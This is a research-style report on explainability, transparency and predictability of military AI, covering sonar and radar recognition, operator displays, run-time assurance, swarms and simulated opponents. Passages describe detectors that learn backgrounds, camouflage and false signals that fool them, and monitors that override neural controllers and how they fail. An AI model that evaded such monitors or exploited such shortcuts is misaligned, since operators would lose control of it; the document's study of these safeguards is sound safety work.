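An explanation helps operators sort alarms only if it tends to look different for real threats and false alarms. A heat map that highlights the echo in all 209 images shows that the network reacted to the echo, but it does not help the operator tell which alarms are real. Explanations would help if, for example, they revealed a regular outline in the shadow in 80% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones.

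| Alarms | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 7.6 | 20 | 28% |
| Without the sign | 1.9 | 180 | 1% |

The crew could then examine the 28 alarms with the sign first. They could not safely discard the other 182, which include a fifth of the threats the detector found.

There is little evidence that real explanations work like this. Natarajan (2024), in *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, and Al-Omari and colleagues showed that software can produce explanations for target images. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) tested explanations on mine-hunting operators. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 experiments with heat maps for many kinds of images.

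| Work | Data | Explanations | People tested | Effect on their performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan | Sonar images from several collections, some of mines | LIME and a variant of it | None reported | Unknown |
| Al-Omari and colleagues | 26,315 aerial images | Shapley values | None | Unknown |
| *AI Explainability and Acceptance* | High-resolution sonar images | Heat maps | Sonar operators | No better classification, slower responses |
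| Müller | 68 experiments | Heat maps | Various | Mixed, often no gain or a loss |

In the mine-hunting tests, operators classified images without aid, with a detector, and with both a detector and heat maps. Half of the operators saw some use in the heat maps, although the maps slowed them down without making them more accurate.

Müller's review suggests that this is because heat maps show only where the network found its evidence, and an operator can usually see the object already. The maps helped more often when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer, than when they had to judge the image. When people judged the image, the maps usually helped only if the AI was right, but an operator most needs help when the AI is wrong. Heat maps therefore seem more useful to testers than to a crew on watch.

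To save operators' time, Digital Shield explains only detections in dangerous classes such as weapons, detections with middling confidence, and any the operator asks about. Al-Omari and colleagues note that shadows in bright desert are often mistaken for trucks. An explanation that highlighted the shadow would give the operator good reason to dismiss the alarm. But if the detector confidently labelled a disguised missile launcher as a civilian vehicle, no explanation would appear unless the operator asked. The team left tests with operators to future work. *From transparency to trust* (2026), a plan for a doctoral project, proposes an experiment on whether explanations for military object detection cause over-reliance.

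Showing operators what a system is doing now may help them more than explaining why it flagged something. The National Academies call this display transparency and expect operators under time pressure to depend mainly on it, while explanations improve their understanding for next time. They describe an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which adding a software agent's reasoning to its basic status increased correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its projections and uncertainty increased correct rejection by another 14%. These results are more encouraging than those for heat maps, perhaps because people could check the reasoning against what they knew of the task.

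### Detectors that recognise the background

Radar recognition has a real counterpart to the invented case of the tank recogniser that had learned to detect mud. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on radar images of vehicles in three forms: whole, with the vehicle blanked out, and with everything except the vehicle blanked out. The images came from MSTAR, which shows ten types of military vehicle, and the newer ATRNet-STAR, which shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain.

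| Accuracy on | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99% | 73% | 99% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 91% | 63% | 87% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 23% | 7% | 31% | 2.5% |

A network could identify nearly three-quarters of the military vehicles from the background alone, because the ground around each type had its own texture in both the training and test images. This shows that a network can use the background, but not that one trained on whole images would. The new scenes are better evidence that it would, since the networks did worse there with the background than without it. Shaya also cites an earlier experiment in which removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%.

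Explanations have exposed this fault too. One team that Shaya cites used heat maps on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used Shapley values to measure the background's contribution. Blanking out the vehicle is simpler because it needs no explanation tool, so a buyer could easily demand that test. Choosing a more specialised network doesn't remove the need for it. One pretrained on about 180,000 radar images scored the same as Shaya's network on whole MSTAR images, but still scored 79% with the vehicle removed.

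The radar's viewing angle also matters. When the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, accuracy averaged 57%, and at 45 degrees it averaged 26%. Shaya also trained networks on data that included most vehicle types at the test angle but showed a few only from other angles. When the gap for those few types was 45 degrees, accuracy on them was 9%, compared with 22% when no type had images at the test angle. The networks mostly labelled them as types that did have images at that angle. An army with a complete set of images of enemy vehicles but an incomplete set for its allies' vehicles might therefore misidentify allies as enemies.

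### Camouflage and false signals

An enemy who knows about such weaknesses could exploit them by parking vehicles on ground that the network associates with something else, or by laying out the kind of camouflage pattern that Svenmarck and colleagues thought might fool a drone. An analyst may spot the trick if an explanation shows that the detector responded to the pattern, but if the detector misses the vehicle, there is no alarm to explain.

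False data are harder to catch this way. Suppose a ship broadcasts a false position well away from a cable. The software will process the data correctly and report that the ship is keeping to its route, and a faithful explanation will include the false position. Comparing sources works better. If radar shows no ship at that position, the message is suspect. If every ship in the area seems to jump sideways at once, the likely cause is interference with satellite navigation.

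DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a tool that applies this idea to live video and sound, highlighting the most relevant changes in both. It argues that an attacker would have to deceive both sensors and make the false explanations plausible. That would make an attack harder, but the tool was at an early stage, and a loudspeaker beside a dummy launcher might be enough to deceive it.

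### The Vincennes and the Patriot

Two older disasters, involving the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003, show how detection fails in combat. Engineers programmed both systems rather than training neural networks on data, so these cases can't show what opaque networks would do. But the crews, like users of such networks, had to decide whether to believe what was on their screens.

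Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry into the Vincennes, which the US Department of Defense reported in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the inquiry's findings with the initial account from Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

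| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The crew also remembered a Mode II signal, a military identification code, but according to Snopes, every console had shown only Mode III, which civilian aircraft also use. The ship called the aircraft on emergency frequencies, but not on the air traffic control frequencies an airliner was most likely to answer.

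The sensors had therefore tracked the airliner fairly well, but the crew misunderstood the data. The failure was not mainly one of predicting how Aegis would behave, nor did opaque software produce a conclusion that nobody could question. Better training in checking a first impression under stress might have helped. So might a display that explained the situation, rather than the software, by showing the evidence against an attack in one place: the aircraft was climbing, was in the corridor and was sending no military code.

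In Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British aircraft, killing three people, and mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Because there were few real targets and many friendly aircraft, even a low rate of misidentification was dangerous.

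According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot batteries had too much autonomy, that their identification systems performed poorly, and that crews could not combine the Patriot's data with those of other sensors. The board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). Exercises in the region had already shown the problem, according to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

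The Army could thus have predicted the errors from its own exercises, but it failed to fix the weakness or to limit the system's autonomy in the meantime. Kwik and Van Engers wrote that the operators did not know about the Patriot's weaknesses, which is compatible with the briefing if the results never reached the crews. The crews should have learned of them in training. They also lacked explanations, since the computers' conclusions appeared to them as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes. A missile icon does not show when the identification is doubtful.

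The Army briefing advised crews to operate the Patriot manually and to designate safe areas for friendly aircraft in advance. Safe areas reduce the danger even when identification fails. Manual control alone is a weaker safeguard, because the crew of the Vincennes made the decision to fire themselves.

### When some of the sensors fail

EDA's second use case, UC02, feeds data from far more sensors into one screen. Radars, cameras and microphones on many platforms monitor a nation's airspace for drones, and AI selects which sensors to use, classifies and tracks the drones, and instructs weapon stations to shoot. If some sensors fail, EDA expects the operators' workload to rise, and the time they spend gathering information from each other may lead to deaths. Operators have to notice the failure before they can fall back on their training and work without the system, but a screen showing no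 drones could mean either that the sky is empty or that a radar has failed.

The simplest remedy is to shade every area that no working sensor has covered in the last few seconds. Each track could also list the sensors that support it, so that an operator who sees "radar only, camera offline" knows to treat the track's label with caution.

A sensor can also keep running but produce poor data, for example because its lens is dirty. Crews could check for this by flying 20 friendly drones through the area each day without identifying them to the software. If the system normally detects 95% of them, it will miss four or more by chance on about one day in 63. If detection has fallen to 70%, it will miss four or more on about nine days in ten. This check doesn't require an explanation of how the network works, but it covers only the kinds of drone the crews fly.

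The number of alarms is another clue. When threats are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so a sudden fall from 200 a day to 80, with the usual traffic, suggests that the detector or its surroundings have changed. This is a reason to send up the test drones, though it does not prove that the system is missing threats.

A crew that notices a fault may have little time to act. The National Academies warn that people supervising very fast AI can't be expected to step in before an error occurs, though they may be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves. A commander could therefore decide beforehand how many sensors or test drones the system may lose before it must stop instructing the weapon stations.

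## Unmanned and autonomous vehicles

Before a drone or unmanned boat sets out, its commander has to decide what it should do if it loses contact with its operator. The vehicle's route and its reactions to obstacles and people also need to be predictable. The practical questions differ between air, land and sea.

| | Route | Obstacles and people | Loss of the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Which airspace and height will it use? | Will it turn, climb or descend to avoid another aircraft? | A winged drone can't stop, so will it circle, land, fly home or carry on? |
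| Land | Which tracks and crossings will it take? | Will it brake for a person, and also for tall grass? | It can stop, but will it block the convoy behind it? |
| Sea | Which side of the channel will it keep to? | Will it give way as a crewed vessel should? | It can cut its engine, but where will it drift? |

A drone that loses its control link follows a preset rule, but no rule is safe in every situation. A drone that flies home may surprise its own side's air defences or lead the enemy to its operator, and one that circles until the link returns may run out of fuel. The crew and the troops below therefore need to know which rule applies on each mission.

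Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people from British defence and security for *Trust equals less death*. Pilots tended to want final control over an automated system and to know what to do if it failed. Junior people in land forces more often trusted equipment completely, and one interviewee said, "I trust something because I'm told to." Ten interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. But if soldiers do trust a vehicle because they are told to, how well founded their trust is depends on how well their superiors know the vehicle.

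### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that a vehicle needs to move differently when observers know its goal than when they are trying to infer it. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, so P(path | goal) is high. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently, so P(goal | path) is high.

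The two can conflict because a path that is very likely for one goal may be almost as likely for another. Imagine an unmanned boat 1,000 metres south of a pair of jetties that stand 200 metres apart. It is bound for the eastern jetty. Its crew knows this, but a harbour patrol does not and thinks the two jetties equally likely. In the model that Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, describe, observers expect efficient movement and find wasteful paths exponentially less likely. If efficiency means a short route, the patrol's estimate is

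P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−e_G / 100)

where e_G is the extra distance in metres that the boat will have covered if it now goes straight to jetty G, compared with having gone straight there from the start. The figure of 100 metres is an assumption about how strongly the patrol expects short routes.

The boat could go directly to the eastern jetty or first swing out to the east. At the halfway point, it is 50 metres east of its starting line on the direct route and 300 metres east on the wide route.

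| Route, seen at the halfway point | Extra distance if bound for the east jetty | Extra distance if bound for the west jetty | P(east jetty given path) | P(path given east jetty), relative to the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 m | 20 m | 55% | 1 |
| Wide | 117 m | 218 m | 73% | 0.31 |

The crew expects the direct route, but when the vehicle is halfway along it, the patrol can do little better than guess the destination. The wide route makes the destination much clearer to the patrol, but the crew considers it less than a third as likely as the direct route and might reasonably wonder whether the steering has failed.

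Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between legible and predictable movement with 432 people recruited online, who watched a moving dot, a robot or a person reach for one of two objects. Legible movements scored 6.75 on a measure that rewarded early correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for predictable movements and 2.5 for random guessing. When viewers knew the goal, they rated how well the movements matched their expectations, and predictable movements scored 0.8 points higher than legible ones on a seven-point scale. Both effect sizes were small.

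The second result did not hold for the robot, whose direct reach matched expectations no better than its curved one. Five more people, asked how they thought the robot would move, each imagined a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. An engineer who programs a vehicle to take the most efficient route can't assume that a new crew will expect that route.

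In another experiment, with usable answers from 297 people, moderate bends in the dot's path made its goal clearer, but larger bends brought no further gain. In a follow-up with 90 people, viewers of the most exaggerated path were less confident halfway through than viewers of a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal. If an armed boat moved like that near a harbour, a patrol might think it was out of control or attacking.

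Dragan and Srinivasa therefore maximise legibility only among paths whose cost, C, stays below a limit β, so that the motion never becomes too strange. A legible path may still pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, because the planner allows a narrower gap to signal the goal. The path also reveals the goal to an enemy as easily as to a harbour patrol. Where secrecy doesn't matter, broadcasting the destination by radio is simpler, so legible motion is mainly useful for people who cannot receive the message, such as fishermen in small boats.

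### Displays for people who supervise several vehicles

One person may have to supervise many vehicles, with software that recommends which to send where. This person can't watch every path and depends on what the screen shows. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, proposed a model for such displays that follows Endsley's three levels of awareness:

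1. **Current plan.** The software shows what it is doing and what it intends, such as "Send boat 2 to the north gate."
2. **Reasoning.** It shows the reasons and constraints behind the plan: "Drone 4 is faster but short of fuel."
3. **Projected outcome.** It shows what should happen next and how uncertain that is: "Arrival in six minutes, or eight if the wind rises."

Researchers have tested the model mainly by giving people a series of missions and recommending a vehicle or plan for each, with some recommendations made wrong on purpose. The best-known experiment is *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). The National Academies cited its gains in correct acceptance and rejection in favour of display transparency. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) repeated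 the experiment with a changed screen and treated uncertainty as a separate addition. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested 131 students on 200 missions each. The table shows how the results changed when the display included more of the three levels.

| Experiment | Use of advice | Trust | Workload | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice | Higher | No increase | No slower |
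| Stowers and colleagues | More accurate overall | Higher | No increase | Slower |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Accepted more right advice but rejected no more wrong advice | Higher | Lower | Faster |

The result for wrong advice in the 2024 experiment is surprising because the fuller display revealed the errors. Students chose between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and visibility to others, with adjustments for rain and similar conditions. A graph showed which conditions the software had taken into account. If the software had overlooked rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. The software was wrong on a quarter of the missions, so each student had 50 chances to catch an error. Students caught no more errors with the graph than without it, and the graph made them more inclined to agree with the software.

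One reason may be that students had to notice something missing and then judge whether it mattered, since some correct recommendations also contained harmless mistakes. People may miss an error even when the explanation is faithful, quick to read and complete enough to expose it.

In the same experiment, half the students were told whether the software was "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%) in each recommendation. When it was less confident, they rejected more incorrect advice but also more correct advice, and overall accuracy did not improve.

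Small details in an explanation can cancel its benefit. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which software advised people on rerouting a convoy of robotic vehicles. Giving the reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", made participants less likely to approve bad route changes without checking. Adding the time of the report, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", left them as complacent as people who had received no reason. The extra words were ambiguous, and their relevance depended on how quickly fog clears. When participants could see details of both routes, the reasons seemed to harm people who were prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

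The 2018 article also describes a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad. Its teammates understood its actions and predicted its future state best when the display covered all three levels, and their workload did not increase. Showing how uncertain the mule's information was did not improve results further, although it had helped in the experiment by Stowers and colleagues. Information about uncertainty may be more important to people planning which vehicles to send than to people walking beside a robot.

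More recently, researchers have looked for ways to get people to examine the extra information. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose on each mission whether to see it. Across two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, the students asked for it on about 41% of missions, and more often when a mission looked difficult. About one in five never asked. Having the choice did not make them more accurate, and in the first experiment it increased their workload. Always showing the extra information did not improve overall accuracy in this study either, but the team did find an improvement when it pooled the results of all its vehicle experiments.

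Warning people that they trust automation too much or too little doesn't seem to improve their decisions. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), software gave participants such warnings and told them to slow down and check the display, but their accuracy did not change. The recommendations themselves may contribute to the problem. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated recommendations from the supporting information and found that people examined the information more carefully when they received no recommendation. However, they still made better and faster choices with recommendations.

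This is fairly good evidence that showing operators a vehicle's plan, reasons and likely outcome helps them use good advice, but not that it protects them from bad advice. Most of these participants were students working outside combat. The software also compared a few named quantities, which are much easier to display than the workings of a neural network that steers a drone.

### When the operator can't see the path or stop the drone

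Showing an operator the projected outcome could be hard for the self-steering drone in EDA's third use case, UC03, because its software may not be able to supply a path in advance. UC03 also counts the pilots of nearby aircraft among the people affected. They see no performance readings, so they need motion they can easily interpret, such as an early and obvious turn to one side. EDA suggests rewarding the software for shorter missions, which could instead favour late turns and narrow gaps. Designers could add a reward for turning early, but would then have to accept longer flights.

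Another EDA annex describes a fictional drone operator who has to predict what her drone will do after she loses contact with it. Enemy jamming often cuts the video link, so the drone can track a vehicle and steer itself through the final approach. It can't tell friend from foe, partly because both sides use similar equipment, and she keeps the autonomous mode off while she flies over her own troops. When enemy armoured vehicles appear, moving fast in clouds of dust, she selects one and confirms the attack. The video cuts out several hundred metres short of the target. She can't call the drone back, and she only learns that it hit the right vehicle because a teammate is watching through another aircraft.

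The story ends well, but this was only the operator's third use of the drone in the field, and she had no estimate of how well it could follow a fast vehicle through dust. An explanation during the final approach would not have reached her either. EDA says operators need to know beforehand which mode the drone is in, when they can take back control, and whether a drone that loses its target will look for the same one or choose another. Whether it is acceptable to use the drone near friendly troops may depend on that last point.

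EDA calls this keeping the human "before the loop". It works only if, after the link fails, the drone stays within limits the operator knew when she confirmed the attack, such as a maximum distance and a rule against switching targets.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can enforce some limits even on software that nobody can explain. Run-time assurance pairs a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple backup whose behaviour engineers have verified. A monitor decides which of them steers. For an unmanned boat that must stay out of a swimming area, it works as follows:

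1. Engineers write the limit as a condition that software can check, such as the distance to the edge of the swimming area.
2. They design a backup that does one simple thing, such as stopping the boat and holding its position, and work out every combination of position and speed from which it can succeed. These are the recoverable states.
3. Several times a second, the monitor takes the network's next command and calculates where the boat could be by the next check, allowing for errors in its sensors.
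4. If every one of those states is recoverable, the monitor passes the command to the engine and rudder.
5. If any is not, the backup takes control, and returns it only when the boat is well clear of the limit.

For a boat heading straight for the swimming area, the monitor must switch no later than at the distance

d = vτ + v² / (2b) + m

where v is the boat's top speed, τ the longest delay before the backup takes effect, b the deceleration that it can count on, and m a margin for error in the measured position. With v = 15 metres per second, τ = 0.5 seconds, b = 1.5 metres per second squared and m = 5 metres, d is 7.5 + 75 + 5 = 87.5 metres.

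If the boat starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one, because the monitor passes only commands that keep it there and otherwise hands control to the backup. This holds regardless of how the network works. The boat would stay out of the swimming area even if the network issued commands at random, so enforcing this one limit doesn't require explaining the network.

The guarantee holds only if the figures used to calculate it are accurate. If a heavy load cut the deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the boat would stop more than 30 metres inside the swimming area. The backup also needs a working engine to hold position against a current. It may also need the positions of other vessels, which many vehicles detect with a neural network. If that network doesn't detect a swimmer outside the marked area, nothing triggers the monitor to intervene.

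Some limits are too vague to enforce. It is easy to check whether a boat is staying 100 metres from the shore, but a rule such as "do not attack civilians" depends on identifying people correctly. Limits can also conflict, as when an aircraft has to climb to avoid the ground and another aircraft is just above it. Finally, a boat that never breaks a limit may still be useless if the margins are so wide that the backup keeps interrupting, and the crew may be tempted to switch the backup off.

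American F-16 fighters have carried a well-known system of this type since 2014, although it overrides a human pilot rather than a neural network. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, software rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. The system has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. The designers made it wait until almost the last moment so that it would rarely interfere with pilots who were flying low on purpose.

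The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. Automatic limits disconnect the software if the aircraft leaves a permitted range of conditions, and safety pilots on board can take over at any time. DARPA announced in April 2024 that AI had flown the aircraft on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against a crewed F-16 at distances as short as about 600 metres. The safety pilots did not have to override the AI during the dogfights.

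This was a real achievement, and the protection around the software made it reasonable to try. But 21 flights provide little evidence of how often the software would need an intervention. Even if none had needed one, the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate would be about 13% of flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same version. The protection can keep the aircraft within its limits, but it doesn't help a wingman predict which way the aircraft will turn.

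Run-time assurance could help with the display problem in UC03. If the software can't show the operator the drone's path, it could at least show the area that the monitor will keep the drone inside for the next minute. This is less informative than a path, but the operator and nearby pilots could rely on it, provided the monitor's assumptions hold.

### Swarms

UC03 has "swarming" and "emergence" in its title, but its text is about how a single drone avoids collisions. Emergence is group behaviour that nobody programmed into any member. It can arise even when each vehicle follows a simple written rule that everybody understands.

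A single drone could patrol twenty sectors of a border sensibly with the rule "fly to the sector that has gone longest without a visit". But if ten drones follow this rule and share the same record of visits, they will all fly to the same sector and leave the other nineteen unwatched. They could avoid this by dividing the sectors among themselves by radio. If the enemy then jams the radio and each drone falls back on the original rule and its last copy of the record, they will bunch together again, just when the enemy is most likely to be crossing.

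Group size can also affect how unmanned vehicles behave. Suppose each boat in an unmanned column changes its speed by 10% more than the boat ahead does. If the leader slows by 1 metre per second, the third boat behind it slows by 1.1³, or 1.3 metres per second, which nobody would notice in a trial. The twentieth slows by 1.1²⁰, or 6.7 metres per second, and the boats behind it may have to swerve. Engineers can calculate this in advance when the rule is written down. If each boat has learned its own way of following, they have to simulate large groups, and the results are reliable only if the simulated boats respond as real ones do.

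Explaining one vehicle's choice doesn't explain what a swarm is doing, and trials of one vehicle, or of four, don't show how forty will behave. Run-time assurance for each vehicle can prevent some collisions, but two boats that meet in a narrow channel may both stop and block it. An operator can't follow forty paths at once, so it is more useful to foresee the area the swarm will stay in, the largest number of vehicles that will enter any part of it, and what the swarm will do if jamming splits it in two. Testers can measure all of these if they use swarms of the size the armed forces intend to use and interrupt the vehicles' communications.

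### The drone boats off California

In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats from several companies off the coast of California. According to Reuters, which obtained videos of the accident, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea made the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as drifting while the other approached from starboard at high speed.

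In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomous software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, which said it stood behind the safety of its product. This explanation of the accidents rests on a single anonymous source, and no public investigation has shown which component failed.

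If that account is right, the accidents had more to do with how the parts interacted than with an opaque neural network. Each program could have passed its own tests and still misread a message from another. A heat map or a list of reasons for the moving boat's course would probably not have prevented the collision. A log of every command and reply would at least let investigators find the message that went wrong.

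The collision also shows that stopping, one of the most common backups, is safe only if nearby vehicles can detect a stopped boat and avoid it. An independent monitor on the moving boat, with its own radar and a direct connection to the engine, might have detected and avoided the stopped boat regardless of what the main software was doing. For the towed vessel, an even simpler device would have been enough, such as a switch that cuts power to the propeller while the tow line is attached.

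Testers could look for such faults before the boats operate near people. They could cut the connection between the autonomous software and the engine while a boat is at full speed, restart one program while the other keeps running, or leave a dummy boat drifting in the fleet's path.

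## Training simulations and negative training

A simulated enemy can cause harm indirectly, because a trainee may learn something false from it and later act on that in a real aircraft.

### From scripts to learned behaviour

Computer-generated forces play enemies, comrades and bystanders such as civilian air traffic. Each has a physical model, which sets how fast it can move and how far its sensors reach, and a behaviour model, which turns what it observes into actions. In *Calculated Moves*, a thesis on simulated air combat, Toubman (2020) described how professionals usually produce a behaviour model. A training specialist writes down what the opponent should do, an expert on the real enemy refines the description, and a programmer turns it into code. The three then test it together and often find situations that nobody wrote a response for.

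Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, a NATO research group, reported in *Modeling CGF Behavior with Machine Learning Techniques* (2016) that half an hour of training can take weeks or months to prepare. The methods for building a simulated opponent differ mainly in what people have to write.

| Method | What people write | How the opponent chooses an action | Can an instructor read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
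| Script | If-then rules | It applies the rules whose conditions hold | Yes, if there are few rules |
| Finite-state machine | States such as "search", "attack" and "evade", and the conditions for moving between them | It follows the instructions for its current state | Yes |
| Behaviour tree | Branches of checks and actions | It works through the branches in a fixed order at every time step | Yes, with some practice |
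| Dynamic scripting | A stock of rules | It favours rules that have earned high weights in earlier fights | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a neural network | A reward | The network calculates an action from what the opponent observes | No |

With the first three methods, people write out how the opponent should behave. *Are We Machine Learning Yet?* (van Oijen and Toubman, 2021) points out that people using reinforcement learning specify only the goal and leave the algorithm to find a way to reach it. Van Oijen and Toubman checked the websites of nine simulation packages and found no mention of machine learning.

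Three years later, Gorton, Strand and Brathen wrote that pilots still trained against predictable opponents, and that instructors had to control many of the opponents' actions by hand (*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, 2024). Technical difficulty is only part of the reason. Customers for tactical simulations also expect "predictable, repeatable results", according to Pete Morrison, an executive at Bohemia Interactive Simulations, whose software the US Army and Marine Corps use (Nextgov, *Adding generative AI to wargame training can improve realism*, 2024).

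### Why scripted opponents become easy to beat

Suppose a simulated pilot always turns hard left when someone gets behind it. A trainee who has seen this a few times will start turning left early and win every time. Most real pilots would notice the trainee anticipating the turn and make a different move.

Toubman argued that the slow production of behaviour models makes this problem worse. Tactics and equipment change quickly, and he cited an estimate that only 10% to 15% of behaviour models are reused. Instructors therefore have few opponents to choose from. Trainees miss the benefits of varied practice and may get bored or look for ways to exploit the software.

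Turning left or right at random would make the opponent harder to predict but not much better, because half the time it might turn towards another aircraft's missiles. A good opponent varies its behaviour according to the situation.

The Dutch Smart Bandits project tried to build opponents like this. NLR, the Netherlands' aerospace research centre, ran it for four years on behalf of the Dutch air force and modelled how pilots coordinate, choose tactics and think. In the final demonstration in 2013, pilots in four F-16 simulators fought four virtual opponents over a simulated North Sea. According to NLR's *Smart Bandits* (2014), the pilots rated the opponents' behaviour as realistic. NLR licenses the software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting good results. Pilots can also find an opponent realistic without learning much from fighting it.

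### A test with F-16 pilots

Toubman used the Smart Bandits software to find out whether a learning algorithm could produce opponents as good as hand-written ones. His method, dynamic scripting, worked as follows:

1. He took four opposing teams that professionals had written, broke their behaviour into rules, and added variants. For example, he paired a 90-degree turn in one direction with a 90-degree turn in the other.
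2. Four simulated red aircraft fought four simulated blue ones 40 times. The red team scored 1 for defeating the whole blue team and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm used the scores to adjust the weight of each rule.
3. The blue team changed its starting formation, and the red team fought it another 40 times.
4. From each group of similar rules, he kept the one with the highest weight. The surviving rules made up the finished opponent.

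In early trials with ordinary scripts, a red aircraft sometimes switched rapidly between attacking one blue aircraft and evading another. Toubman thought this might be effective, but no human pilot would fly that way, so he changed the algorithm to build finite-state machines, which keep an aircraft in one state until there is a reason to leave it.

Sixteen serving F-16 pilots and one former pilot then fought the hand-written and learned opponents in a simulator, without knowing which were which. Five weapons instructors, who also did not know which were which, watched recordings and rated the opponents on nine statements, from 1 ("never" or "strongly disagree") to 5 ("always" or "strongly agree"). The table shows six of the nine statements.

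| What the instructors rated | Hand-written | Learned | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came close enough to matter | 3.18 | 3.92 | Different |
| Responded to the reach of the pilots' weapons | 2.75 | 3.33 | Different |
| Threatened the pilots as they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |
| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
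| Tested the pilots' skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |

The ratings for the other three statements were also equivalent. Toubman found the two clear differences encouraging because they suggested that the learned opponents were more challenging. However, one instructor found some of their manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they brought no obvious tactical advantage.

The standard for "equivalent" was fairly loose. For the six statements that met it, the allowed difference in average ratings was between 0.6 and 0.9 points on a scale spanning only four points. The learned opponents also consisted of the professionals' own rules and small variations on them, so a strong resemblance was likely. A neural network trained from scratch might have done much worse or behaved much more strangely.

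Toubman concluded that the learned opponents were valid for training "to a moderate extent". He left their effect on what trainees learn to future research.

### What trainees and instructors need

Trainees' need for an opponent they can't memorise can conflict with instructors' need for one that will produce the situation being taught. Petty (2003), in *Benefits and Consequences of Automated Learning in Computer Generated Forces Systems*, gave the example of a course on defending against hasty attacks (those made with little preparation). If the software controlling the opponent learns that hasty attacks usually fail, it will stop making them, and the trainees will never practise the defence. The software may also become so good that trainees become discouraged.

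Sometimes the lesson even requires the enemy to make a mistake. *Requirements for Future SAFs* (Wray, Priest et al., 2015) describes an exercise in which a pilot must intercept one enemy group and then another behind it. (SAFs, or semi-automated forces, are computer-generated forces that need some human control.) If the pilot loses time on a defensive manoeuvre, the second group may catch up, turning two separate intercepts into one confused fight. The instructor can prevent this by making the second group turn away for a while. This is poor tactics for the enemy, but it gives the trainee the intended practice. The instructor should mention the change afterwards, or the trainee may conclude that a real enemy would also turn away.

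Wray and colleagues want software to make such adjustments, because an instructor who is steering aircraft has less time to coach. The opponent's behaviour would then reflect the needs of the lesson as well as the enemy's tactics, and the debrief would need to distinguish the two.

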